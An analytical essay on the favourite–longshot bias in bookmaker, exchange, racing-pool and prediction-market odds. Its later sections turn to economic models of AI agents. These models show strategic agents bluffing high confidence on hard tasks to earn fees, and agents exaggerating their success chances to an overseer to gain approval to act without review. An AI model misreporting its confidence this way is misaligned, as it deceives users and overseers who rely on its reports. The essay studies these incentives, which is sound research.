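The football comparison requires converting odds into probabilities, and the usual method of dividing out the overround may itself have produced some of the gap. *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models* (Koning and Zijm, 2022) compares that method with a less common one based on Shin's model, which allows for a possible favourite–longshot bias.

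Dividing by the total is right only if the bookmaker adds its margin in proportion to each probability. The table shows an invented example in which the bookmaker knows the true chances of three results and adds the same margin, 3.5 percentage points, to each.

| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 48.0% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 100% |
| Implied by the odds | 51.5% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 110.5% |
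| After dividing by the total | 46.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Average loss on a bet | 6.8% | 11.7% | 12.0% | |

After the adjustment, the bookmaker seems to overestimate away wins by 0.7 points, although its own estimate was perfect. This error grows with the overround. An exchange whose odds added up to 101.5%, with the margin split in the same way, would appear to put away wins at 25.7%. The two sellers would then seem to disagree by 0.6 points even though both knew the right answer. That is more than half of the one-point gap in the real data, so a good part of the gap could come from the adjustment, depending on how the eight bookmakers divided their margins.

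However, the bias in the last row of the table is real. Whichever adjustment is used, someone who backs the away team loses nearly twice as much per pound as someone who backs the home team. The three losses average 10.2%, while the usual calculation from the overround gives 9.5%. Whelan notes in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* that the average bet loses more than this calculation suggests.

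Comparing loss rates avoids the adjustment but can mislead, because an exchange's commission reduces average returns more on outsiders than on favourites. Suppose the exchange odds are exactly fair and the commission is 5% of winnings. A bettor who backs a team with an 80% chance of winning loses 1% of her stake on average, and one who backs a team with a 20% chance loses 4%. A researcher who measured returns after commission would find an apparent favourite–longshot bias even though the odds had none.

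AI systems are easier to test in this respect because a provider charges its fee separately. Nobody has to remove a margin from a stated confidence of 90% before comparing it with the results.

### Lower costs and different customers

An exchange is also cheaper to use than a bookmaker, so bettors can correct smaller pricing errors. When an away team's true chance of winning is 25.6%, for example, betting on it with a bookmaker that adds a proportional margin of 10.5% is profitable only if the bookmaker's own estimate is below about 23.2%. On an exchange with a 5% commission, the same bet is profitable if the price implies a chance below 24.6%.

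Exchange customers can also bet directly against a probability that is too high. A customer who thinks a bookmaker has overestimated the away team has to back both of the other results, and pays the margin on each. In the same example, commission means that laying the away team on the exchange is profitable only when the price implies more than 26.6%. Betfair's average of 26.3% is just below that threshold, so even well-informed customers may have had no reason to correct it.

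Bookmakers and exchanges also attract different customers. Exchange customers have to understand laying and often compare prices. An exchange could therefore look better simply because it has few of the loyal customers to whom bookmakers offer the worst odds.

Asian handicap bookmakers have the same stake in the result as retail bookmakers, but Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite–longshot bias in their odds. Exchange operators have no such stake, yet Whelan reports in *Agreeing to Disagree* that bettors who accept offered odds on Betfair still lose more heavily on longshots. The bias can therefore occur when the seller has no stake in the result, and a stake does not always produce it.

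A bookmaker's financial stake may still affect its odds where weak competition lets it keep offering inaccurate but profitable ones. Comparisons of bookmakers and exchanges on the same events are consistent with this, but they can't show how much of the difference between the two would remain if an exchange had a bookmaker's costs and customers.

### Keeping out the customers who win

A bookmaker that offers a wrong price can protect itself by changing the price or by limiting the bettors who take advantage of it. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New entry, strategic diversity and efficiency in soccer betting markets*, found bookmakers of both kinds in football. What they call book-balancers actively adjust their odds as bets come in and restrict few customers, while position-takers seldom change their odds but actively restrict informed bettors. Prices differed enough between bookmakers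 to offer sure profits, but these practices stopped informed bettors from collecting them.

A limit on stakes can make a wrong price almost harmless to the bookmaker. In the earlier example of a shaded point spread, a bettor who backed every underdog would make an average profit of about 1.2%, or £12 on each £1,000 bet. If the bookmaker limits her to £10 a bet, her average profit falls to 12 pence, and the bookmaker can leave the price unchanged for everyone else.

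The most recent official figures for Britain, covering 2024, come from *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), by the chief executive of the Gambling Commission, the regulator. Some of the largest online firms had restricted 643,779 (4.31%) of the 14.9 million active accounts they reported on for commercial reasons. Of the restricted accounts, 62% had a lower maximum stake, the most common measure, and 52% had been closed, often after the firm first lowered the stake. Nearly 59% of the accounts with lower limits could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

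Customers in profit made up 46.78% of the restricted accounts but only 25.42% of all active accounts. These figures imply that the firms had restricted about 8% of accounts in profit and 3% of accounts in loss. Winning clearly raises the chance of a restriction, but most winners are not restricted. Many of them have probably placed a few lucky bets and pose no threat to the bookmaker. Just over half of the restricted customers had lost money overall, which suggests that firms don't look only at profits. A bookmaker might, for example, restrict someone who keeps taking odds just before they shorten, whether or not those bets have won so far.

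Restrictions seem to be far more common among committed bettors. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* describes a survey of almost 10,000 people, 31.9% of whom said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the previous year, up from 25.6% in 2023. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Commission's 4.31%, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond and one person may hold accounts with several firms. But the bettors most likely to find a wrong price are probably also over-represented among a racing newspaper's readers.

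A retail bookmaker loses money to well-informed customers and turns some of them away. An exchange operator has much less reason to exclude them, since other customers pay their winnings and the operator collects commission on them, so it lets their bets move the price. An operator's financial stake in the outcome could therefore also affect the accuracy of its odds in this way.

Restrictions prevent bettors from profiting from a bookmaker's wrong price, but researchers can still detect it because even a restricted bettor can see the odds and write them down.

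British law allows bookmakers to restrict winning customers' accounts. Rhodes says that firms may manage their commercial liabilities as they wish but may not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and that being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic. The Commission is considering only whether firms should explain more clearly how, when and why they restrict accounts. Australia goes further, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, with a "minimum bet" rule that lets customers bet enough to win a specified amount. Under such a rule, a bookmaker that posts a wrong price must accept bets at that price up to the limit, even from a customer who usually wins.

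## The favourite–longshot bias in markets where bettors set the prices

At American racetracks, bettors set the odds rather than a bookmaker. Under this pari-mutuel system, the track pools all the bets on a race, keeps a fixed share and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, so it earns the same amount whichever horse wins. If longshots are still unusually bad bets in such a market, the favourite–longshot bias can arise without a seller who gains from wrong odds.

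### Racing pools

Suppose bettors put $100,000 into a pool and the track keeps 20%. If a horse that attracted $1,000 wins, its backers receive $80 for each dollar staked. If its true chance of winning is 1%, the same as its share of the money, they lose 20% on average, which is the track's share. If its true chance is 0.5%, they lose 60% on average. The track takes the same percentage from the whole pool, so any large difference between the losses on favourites and longshots must come from how bettors divide their money.

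Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, examined all 6.4 million starts by horses in US races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, random bets lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Griffith first noticed the pattern in 1949, and it changed little over the next fifty years.

Snowberg and Wolfers found the bias equally evident in the United States, where bettors set the odds through a pool; in Britain, where bookmakers set them; and in Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. Bookmakers shading the odds can't explain the American bias. But earlier studies found no bias in betting pools on more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan.

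### Love of risk or misjudged chances

Bettors may accept heavy losses on longshots because they enjoy a small chance of a large win, or they may overestimate how often longshots win. Ordinary bets on the winner can't show which explanation is right, because either could produce the same pattern of losses.

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to bets on combinations of horses. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two finishers in the right order. If one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1, those odds imply chances of winning of 20% and 10%, ignoring the track's share. If the 4/1 horse wins, the horses left to compete for second place had a combined 80% chance of winning, so the 9/1 horse's implied chance of coming second is 10/80, or 12.5%. Multiplying 20% by 12.5% gives 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 44/1.

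If bettors judge each step separately and make the same errors as on ordinary bets, exactas should pay about these odds. If they love risk, they should accept worse odds on an exacta, as they do on a single horse with an equally small chance of winning. The average odds on such exactas were 39/1 and 44/1.

Misjudgement also predicted prices better across all 197,551 exactas in the sample, with an average error of 28.0% against 34.3% for love of risk. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the errors were 57.4% for misjudgement and 100% for love of risk. Errors this large leave much for other theories to explain. The test also depends on bettors working through a combination one step at a time. If they judged its chance as a whole, the two explanations would predict the same prices.

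### What other bettors know

Bettors who neither love risk nor misjudge their own evidence can still produce the bias if each knows something the others don't. For example, suppose two horses are evenly matched and ten bettors each have an independent tip that is right 60% of the time. Each stakes $1 on the tipped horse without seeing the other bets. If six back one horse and four back the other, the pool implies a 60% chance for the favourite. But six tips against four make its chance 69%, so the pool underrates the favourite and overrates the outsider.

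If the bettors could see the split before the pool closed, they would add money to the favourite until the gap disappeared, so the rules on when people bet and what they can see matter. Ottaviani and Sørensen compared pools with fixed-odds betting and showed that the size of the bias depends on the market's rules when bettors have private information.

Even the list of odds that a market permits can create a bias. If a bookmaker wants to quote decimal odds of 91 but its list jumps from 67 to 101, rounding down to 67 cuts the backer's average return by 26%. Rounding a favourite's odds from 1.93 to 1.91 cuts it by only 1%. A pool rounds the payout instead. If a track rounds down to the nearest ten cents, a favourite that should pay $1.19 pays $1.10, a cut of nearly 8%, while a longshot that should pay $87.19 loses only 0.1%.

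Koch and Shing (2008), in *Bookmaker and Pari-Mutuel Betting*, found that bookmakers create a favourite–longshot bias when they round to the fixed set of odds they quote, and that rounding in pari-mutuel betting pushes towards the reverse bias. Rounding could therefore explain part of the bias in bookmakers' odds even if bookmakers don't intend to exploit longshot backers. It can't explain the bias in American racing, where betting is pari-mutuel and rounding should help longshots.

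### Kalshi's cheap contracts

Prediction markets let customers trade contracts on elections, the weather, economic statistics and much else. Kalshi, the first with a US federal licence, opened in 2021. A YES contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. As on Betfair, makers post offers and takers accept them.

In May 2025, for example, a taker could pay 32 cents for a contract on monthly US inflation above 0.3%, or 72 cents for the opposite contract. The two prices add up to $1.04. The extra 4 cents resembles a bookmaker's overround, but it goes to the makers rather than to Kalshi.

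In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 contracts traded up to April 2025. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for under a day. For each remaining contract, they took the last price before closing and, where available, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days back. This gave 313,972 prices, counting both YES and NO.

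Kalshi's prices were generally good predictors and became more accurate as closing time approached. But bettors who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of the money they spent, including takers' fees. Losses were smaller on higher-priced contracts, and contracts above 50 cents made small profits.

The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though without fees any money one trader loses goes to another. The average can be negative because it gives every contract equal weight, however little it cost. Suppose YES costs 5 cents, NO costs 95 cents and the event has a 3% chance of happening. On average, YES buyers lose 40% and NO buyers gain about 2%. Those two returns average −19%, although the two buyers together pay $1 and get back $1.

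Kalshi's records show which side of each trade posted the offer, so Bürgi and colleagues could calculate returns for makers and takers separately.

| | Average return before fees | Average return after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | −9.64% | −9.64% |
| Takers | about −30% | −31.46% |
| All contracts | about −20% | about −21% |

Makers paid no fee in this period. Every trade has one maker and one taker, so the takers' figure before fees can be calculated from the other figures. Fees therefore explain only a percentage point or two of the takers' losses, and most of the rest comes from the prices they accepted. Takers also bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average.

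Bürgi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which traders disagree. The most confident become takers, because they would rather pay more than risk missing the trade. But disagreement alone doesn't explain the data. If traders were right on average, makers would profit from the takers' extreme views, especially on cheap contracts, but makers lost money on those contracts too.

The model fits the observed returns if traders' average belief is about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, which is right for most events, but it raises the average belief about an event with a 5% chance to about 9%, nearly double the true probability. They chose the model's settings to match those returns, so the fit shows only that small errors of judgement could produce the losses. Snowberg and Wolfers' racing results also favour misjudgement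 as the explanation, which makes it more credible.

Kalshi's one-cent price grid may add to the bias. Traders can't pay less than 1 cent, so buyers of a contract with a 0.3% chance of paying out must lose at least 70% on average. But takers typically also lost heavily on contracts costing 11 to 20 cents, where the grid matters much less.

The bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but it persisted in the rest, where busier markets were no more accurate. It seemed weaker in 2025 than in 2024. Traders can't easily profit from correcting it, because makers' more expensive contracts returned 2.6% on average with a standard deviation of 33%, and half of all contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total.

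### Too much money on YES

Some of the optimism on Kalshi is a general belief that events will happen, not a bias towards unlikely events in particular. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026, comparing "single-name" markets, about one person or company, with markets on broad measures such as inflation and share indices. In single-name markets, YES cost too much across the whole range of prices, whereas under the favourite–longshot bias it costs too little for likely events.

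Takers bought YES in 60% of single-name trades, but only 31% of trades were in markets where YES won. The makers on the other side won 63.4% of contracts. They gained an average of 16.34 cents when they won and lost an average of 23.13 cents when they lost, for an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract, compared with 0.82 cents in the broad markets.

These profits are consistent with the makers' 9.64% average loss in Bürgi and colleagues' data, because the two results come from different samples and average returns differently. Suppose a maker buys one contract for 95 cents that has a 97% chance of paying $1 and another for 5 cents that has a 4% chance. The first gains 2 cents on average and the second loses 1 cent, so the maker makes money overall. But the first returns about 2% and the second −20%, so the average percentage return is about −9%.

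Bartlett and O'Hara also show how market makers can cover their losses to insiders with what they win from optimistic customers. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi ran a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, members of a university fraternity bought NO contracts on a tip that he would not. The makers lost money on those contracts but won more from other takers who bought YES, and finished $29,274 ahead.

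In Shin's models, a bookmaker offers worse odds on longshots to protect itself from insiders. Kalshi's makers compete with one another, and none can set the odds alone. Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that a comparable mispricing arises there even though no one acts as a bookmaker.

### Accurate prices and losing takers on Betfair

In Whelan's model of Betfair, people who accept offers (takers) can lose the most on longshots even when prices are right on average. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning and a taker backs it at odds that imply 11%. The taker loses about 9% on average. The maker, who offered the bet, needs to win 89% of the time to break even and wins 90%, for a profit of about 1%. The same one-point gap costs takers much less on a favourite, so their returns show a favourite–longshot pattern even though bettors in the model are right on average and nobody has shaded the odds.

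Whelan's pre-match football data from 2022 to 2024 fit this well. The last odds before 200,622 matches showed no bias. In a sample of 902,568 bets, takers lost 2.5% after commission and makers gained 0.6%, and takers lost more on bets that were less likely to win.

The pattern changed late in matches. At about the 87th minute, the takers' least likely bets lost roughly 70%, and makers who backed longshots did almost as badly. Whelan points out that if bettors always overrated small chances, both groups should have lost on longshots before kick-off too. He suggests that people judge probabilities worse when they have to decide quickly. On Kalshi, makers' losses on cheap contracts were also heavier at closing time than in the days before. But time pressure can't fully explain the losses there, because takers lost heavily on cheap contracts even a week before closing.

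Bettors on Betfair may sometimes overrate favourites rather than longshots. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, studied 1,004 English Premier League matches from 2009 to 2014 and found that the odds before kick-off exaggerated favourites' chances. Backing the longshots that their analysis identified as underrated would have returned 40% on home teams and 56% on away teams before commission. They calculated those returns from the same matches they used to find the bias, so the figures overstate what a bettor could have expected. But the same rule returned 51.9% on 175 bets in the 2019–20 season.

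Whelan suspects that their sample was too small or unrepresentative. His own result doesn't settle this, because three Premier League seasons contain only 1,140 matches, less than 1% of his sample. A bias confined to that league could easily go undetected in his data.

Angelini and colleagues reason that, because no bookmaker sets the odds, any bias should come from the bettors. But some of those bettors may be bookmakers, since they also say that bookmakers use the exchange to hedge their risks and to profit from mispriced odds.

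### How a platform can regain a stake

Bettors can produce the favourite–longshot bias without a house that sets the odds, so finding it in a bookmaker's odds doesn't prove that the bookmaker shaded them. The bookmaker may still have done so, because a firm that knows its customers overrate longshots can offer worse odds on them. The customers' mistake and the firm's motive may both contribute to the bias.

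An exchange operator that only collects fees has no stake in which side wins, but it can still benefit from its customers' mistakes. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the price. Takers who overrate such contracts bring in fees, and makers profit from their losses, which gives makers a reason to post offers. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that these losses keep trading cheap and plentiful even in markets with many insiders. Kalshi therefore has little immediate financial reason to correct its customers' optimism, although customers who keep losing may eventually leave.

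The operator would have a more direct stake if it owned a market maker or shared in its profits. Makers earned about $5 million on the 260 million contracts in Bartlett and O'Hara's single-name sample, or 1.91 cents per contract. Much of that money came from people who overpaid for YES, so a platform with an affiliated maker would benefit if they kept overpaying. The platform would still have less control over prices than a bookmaker, because other makers could undercut its affiliate's offers.

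Kalshi has commercial ties with some makers. It gives designated firms lower fees and adjusted position limits in return for a promise to quote prices on both sides of a market. *The Wall Street Journal* named the trading firm Susquehanna International Group as the first. Such an arrangement doesn't in itself give Kalshi a share of the makers' profits. Kalshi says that large institutional makers supply only about 5% of matched bids, and that more than 2,000 smaller makers supply the rest.

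Outsiders would struggle to measure an affiliate's influence on Kalshi's prices, because the public data don't identify accounts across markets. Polymarket, a larger prediction market, settles trades on a blockchain, where anyone can follow each wallet's positions. But wallet owners can stay anonymous, so researchers would still need the platform to identify an affiliate's wallets.

### Claims about accuracy

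Both platforms invite customers to treat prices as forecasts. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 resolved Polymarket markets, notes that Polymarket states that its trading prices are probabilities. Kalshi displays the last price paid for YES as a percentage. In the inflation example, its site showed 28%, although a new buyer had to pay 32 cents. Bürgi and colleagues take this display to imply that events priced at 60 cents should happen 60% of the time, and conclude that users shouldn't read the prices as unbiased probabilities.

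Prices on Kalshi gave Donald Trump a high chance of winning the 2024 presidential election when most polls suggested a close race. He won, but one correct forecast is little evidence that the prices were well calibrated.

A platform that scored itself could choose measures that hide the bias. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more. At those prices, errors of a few points barely affect the Brier score but can cost buyers of cheap contracts much of their money. The platform could also score only its closing prices. In the same data, the average error fell steadily as closing approached, then dropped sharply on the last day.

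Critics of Polymarket have raised a different concern, that some traders already know the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* looks at bets of at least $2,500 on contracts priced at 35 cents or less. Of these bets, 14% won across the site and 25% won in political markets. The Collective uses successful longshots of this kind as one indicator of insider trading. The figures don't show whether Polymarket has a favourite–longshot bias, because 35 cents is the highest price included, not the average. If the average price was 14 cents, a 14% success rate would match it. The higher rate in politics doesn't prove that insiders were trading either, since those bets may have been at higher prices.

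A platform that advertises its accuracy also has conflicting incentives about insider trading. In the Bezos market, the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 cents as the fraternity members bought NO, which turned out to be correct. Keeping them out would have protected the people who traded against them, but it would have made the platform's forecast less accurate. Kalshi has punished traders for using inside information at least twice.

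## Models of an AI system that is paid when users rely on it

Which errors in a probability are profitable depends on how the seller earns its money. The table compares a bookmaker and an exchange operator with three types of AI provider that charge in different ways.

| Seller | Source of income | Error that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | Customers' losing bets | Too high a probability for results that customers will back at poor odds |
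| Exchange operator | Commission on winnings | None directly, though mistakes that increase trading bring in more commission |
| AI provider, pay per use | A fee for each task | Too much confidence on tasks that users would otherwise keep |
| AI provider, flat subscription | The same fee however many tasks users send | Too much confidence before a sale or renewal, too little on tasks that are expensive to run |
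| AI provider, commission on purchases | A share of what users spend | Too much confidence in products that pay commission, too little in their rivals |

In Levitt's model, a bookmaker profits from a wrong probability only if its customers lean towards one side. A provider that charges by the task can profit from one without such a bias, because almost any user is more willing to hand over a task when the stated chance of success is 90% than when it is 60%.

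A flat subscription has mixed effects because the provider wants users to think well enough of the system to renew, but gains nothing from extra tasks. With commission, whether the provider gains from overconfidence or underconfidence depends on the product. A shopping assistant that earns 5% on one laptop and nothing on another gains by being too sure of the first and too doubtful about the second. The subscription and commission cases are inferences from how such firms charge, whereas Arghal and colleagues have worked out the pay-per-use case mathematically.

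### The user's decision

Their model, the Confidence Game, puts the engineer's choice in general terms. If a finished task is worth r to the user, her own effort costs e and the agent's fee is c, she gets r − e by doing the work herself and an average of rp − c from an agent that succeeds with probability p. Delegating is therefore better when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a user, her effort costs $6 and the agent's fee is $2. Doing the work herself leaves her with $4, so she should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

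The agent knows its true chance of success on each task, which takes one of two values. For example, it might be 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, with half the tasks easy. The agent reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while what Arghal and colleagues call a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user can't tell which kind she has.

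If every agent were honest, she would delegate the easy tasks for an average of $7 each and do the hard ones herself for $4, an average of $5.50 per task. Suppose instead that half the agents are strategic and always claim high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, she gets high reports on 25 easy tasks from honest agents and on 25 easy and 25 hard tasks from strategic agents. Two-thirds of the high reports are for easy tasks, so tasks with high reports succeed 70% of the time. She still delegates them because this rate is above 60%.

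She now averages $4.75 per task, so the agent is worth 75 cents a task to her instead of $1.50, even though she knows exactly how the strategic agents behave. She can work out that a high report means 70%, but she can't tell which of the tasks with high reports are the hard ones. Strategic agents collect $2 per task, and honest ones collect $1.

She will tolerate only so much bluffing (claiming high confidence on a hard task). If only a third of the tasks were easy, tasks reported with high confidence would succeed exactly 60% of the time. With any fewer honest agents, she would stop delegating, and the honest agents would lose her business too.

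### Why honesty breaks down

Arghal and colleagues show that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one player could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose the user believes that every agent reports truthfully. She will then attribute any failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 10% of the time. So a strategic agent with a hard task can claim high confidence, collect $2 and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. The claim also makes the agent look more able, because more able agents find more tasks easy.

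The proof covers both periods of a two-period game. It assumes that in the last period the players avoid any outcome that both could improve on, such as the user rejecting every report when she could profitably accept the high ones. The result applies only to agents that care about fees. The model also assumes that some other agents are honest, without explaining where they come from.

### When reputation restrains inflation

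In the first period, a strategic agent also has to consider its fee in the second. How much this restrains the agent depends on whether the user would stop trusting it after a single failure.

To extend the example, suppose that half the agents are able and find 70% of tasks easy, that the rest find only 30% easy, and that strategic agents always bluff. If a high report ends in failure, the user's belief that her agent is honest falls from 50% to 11%, and her belief that it is able falls from 50% to 39%. She then puts the chance that its next high report will succeed at 58.7%, so she stops delegating. If the agent had succeeded, she would have put that chance at 70.8% and kept delegating.

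A strategic agent facing a hard task can admit that the task is hard or bluff. If it admits this, it earns nothing now, but the user concludes that it is honest and will trust its next high report. If it bluffs, it earns $2 now and has a 70% chance of losing $2 later. If the agent values the current and next fees equally, bluffing gains $2 and costs $1.40 on average, so it always bluffs. Reputation starts to deter bluffing only when the next fee counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as the current one.

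That condition is easy to meet if the second period represents years of future business. But the restraint is weak even then, since strategic agents in this example still bluff on 66% of hard tasks. They can't stop altogether, because the user would go back to treating failures as bad luck and bluffing would again carry no penalty. The bluffing rate settles at the level where one failure leaves the user undecided about delegating again.

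Putting more weight on future fees doesn't reduce the rate any further, but it does change how often the user forgives a failure. If the next fee counts double, for instance, she forgives 29% of failures, which is just enough to make bluffing and honesty equally profitable on a hard task.

More trust leads to more bluffing. If the user starts out believing that 60% of agents are honest instead of 50%, strategic agents bluff on 92% of hard tasks. Above about 62%, she keeps using an agent after a single failure, so strategic agents always bluff. A provider with a good reputation may therefore be able to exaggerate more than an unknown one, at least until failures accumulate.

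### Why an agent might understate its confidence

The Confidence Game also has equilibria in which strategic agents report low confidence on easy tasks. This can benefit them only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so the meaning of the reports can reverse only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones.

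If 30% of agents are honest, for example, strategic agents would have to report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on at least 43% of the hard ones. The user would learn to treat high confidence as a warning and prefer low-confidence reports. A real market seems unlikely to settle into this reversed pattern, and in the accompanying experiments the language model almost never understated its confidence.

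An adviser that earns no fee from being chosen has a simpler reason to understate its confidence. In a model by Camara and Dupuis, the expert profits only from a good reputation. The audience learns less about whether the expert was right if the expert advises against acting, so the expert leans towards that advice. Arghal and colleagues contrast this expert with the agent in the Confidence Game, where discouraging the user costs the agent its fee. Under a flat subscription, discouraging the user would cost the provider nothing and would save computing power. A subscription could therefore lead a system to understate its confidence on hard tasks. This would be safer for the engineer than a system that overstates its confidence, but would leave her doing work that the agent could have done.

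### Cancelling the expert's stake

The user in the Confidence Game can't change how the agent earns its money. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) examines what a user could achieve if she were able to change it.

A mayor is choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would get a small kickback if the mayor rented it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 40% or more and pays the forecaster according to the Brier score, and that the kickback is worth 0.05 on the same scale. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects to lose only 0.01 by saying 40%, and so gains by exaggerating. The same is true of any estimate between about 18% and 40%.

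Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert for accuracy and subtract whatever the expert gains from the decision. The mayor would deduct 0.05 from the forecaster's payment whenever she rented the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the reward for accuracy remains, and the forecaster does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. Adding 0.05 when the mayor chooses the park works just as well, and the forecaster is more likely to agree to it, but it costs her more. She would be better off with another forecaster if this one's stake in the decision were large compared with her own.

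The mayor also needs to know how much the kickback is worth. If she deducts 0.04 instead of 0.05, the forecaster still exaggerates when the true estimate is between 30% and 40%. These errors do her fairly little harm, because the two venues are almost equally good near her threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the incentive to exaggerate but not remove it, since the forecaster could guess the threshold.

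For the coding agent, the deduction would equal the provider's profit from being chosen. The engineer can't see that profit, which depends on computing costs and on any later business the job brings in, and no provider would readily give it up. Charging only for successful work sounds more practical, but in the worked example a hard task would still bring in 60 cents on average, so a strategic agent would keep bluffing unless the task cost more than that to run.

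### Raising the bar

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) takes the payments as fixed and lets the overseer choose only which reports to approve. Its main application is an AI agent that asks to act without human review. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and the agent benefits separately from being approved.

Suppose the overseer benefits from approving agents whose chance of success is above 60%. Agents report their own chance and are scored with a quadratic rule, like the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.04 to them in score units. If the overseer approves every report of 60% or more, an agent with a 45% chance loses 0.15² = 0.0225 in expected score by claiming 60% and gains 0.04 from approval. Every agent with a chance above 40% will be approved, because exaggerating by less than 20 percentage points loses less than 0.2² = 0.04.

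The overseer can fix this by raising the bar to 80%. An agent with exactly a 60% chance would lose 0.2² = 0.04 by claiming 80%, which equals the value of approval. Agents below 60% would lose more than they gained, so they report honestly and the overseer rejects them. Agents above 60%, the break-even probability, gain by claiming at least 80%, so the overseer approves all of them and no others. With this score, the bar is the break-even probability plus the square root of the value of approval.

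The reports are still wrong. Every agent with a true chance between 60% and 80% claims 80%, but if their true chances are spread evenly over that range, they succeed only 70% of the time on average. This doesn't hurt an overseer who only has to say yes or no, but it would mislead a clinician who reads the figure as a patient's risk or an insurer who uses it to set a premium.

No approval rule can both sort the agents correctly and keep their reports honest. Suppose the overseer approved each request with a probability equal to the reported confidence. Under the quadratic score, agents would add 2 points to their true figure, which a reader could subtract. But an agent with a 30% chance of success would win approval about a third of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no such straight-line rule can separate good agents from bad ones, and that the rules that do, including the overseer's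 best one, make some agents inflate their reports.

The cut-off can be gradual. In this example, the overseer could reject all reports below 70%, approve all those above 80%, and let the probability of approval rise steadily in between. If the probability rose more slowly than this, the approval rule would no longer sort perfectly.

A more serious difficulty is that the right bar depends on the score and on how much the agent values approval. With the same numbers and a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, the bar would be about 73%. If approval were worth 0.09 instead of 0.04, the quadratic bar would have to be 90%, and leaving it at 80% would let in agents with a chance as low as 50%. If approval were worth more than 0.16, even requiring agents to claim 100% would not keep the weaker ones out. The overseer could respond by approving only some of the agents that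 claimed 100%. If approval were worth 0.32, approving half of them would deter every agent below 60%, but it would also turn away half of the good ones.

The engineer with the coding agent can't use this solution, because nobody deducts anything from the provider's income when a forecast is wrong. If she raises her bar from 60% to 95%, a strategic agent can claim 95%. Raising the bar works only when exaggeration is penalized, and in the Confidence Game the only penalty is damage to the agent's reputation.

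### Longer relationships and other users

Arghal and colleagues defend their two-period game by treating the second period as a summary of everything that follows. However long the relationship lasts, the agent must weigh today's fee against the reputation that brings in later fees. This simplification seems reasonable for the basic trade-off, but less so for what the user can learn. An engineer who has delegated 300 tasks can compare the agent's stated confidence with its results in a way she can't after one failure.

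Large exaggerations are much easier to detect from a long record than small ones. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration scales with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a 5-point exaggeration takes about 16 times as many results as detecting a 20-point one. The Confidence Game can't represent mild exaggeration, because its agents have only two possible reports. In a longer game where agents could report any percentage, reputation might well prevent the largest exaggerations but still allow ones of a few points.

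The model may also overstate the effect of reputation. Its single user can also represent many users who all see the same public record, but real users mostly see their own results, so a failed task may harm the provider's standing with only one customer. On the other hand, the model's user has no rival provider to turn to and never delegates a task just to test the agent, which a careful firm could do before signing a contract.

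She might also check an answer before relying on it. Doula, Herzog, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their framework, an assistant gives a recommendation with a signal of its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or spends resources to verify it. They argue that such signals shape users' habits over time, so designers should consider what users gain or lose by responding to them.

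Arghal and colleagues ran a pilot study with 180 participants. They report that telling users after each item whether the assistant had been right, and scoring the users' choices, increased verification and roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. This is encouraging, but the assistant followed a fixed rule for reporting its uncertainty and could not exploit the users. People also rarely get such immediate feedback outside an experiment. When they do, a provider has less to gain from bluffing, because users can find out that an answer is wrong before they act on it.

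### Whose payoff it is

The agent in the Confidence Game knows the user's costs and can work out her 60% threshold. A real provider can seldom do this, but it doesn't need to know anyone's threshold to increase its sales. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. An agent that states 70% confidence will win tasks from 40% of users, and one that states 90% will win tasks from 80%, which doubles the provider's immediate sales.

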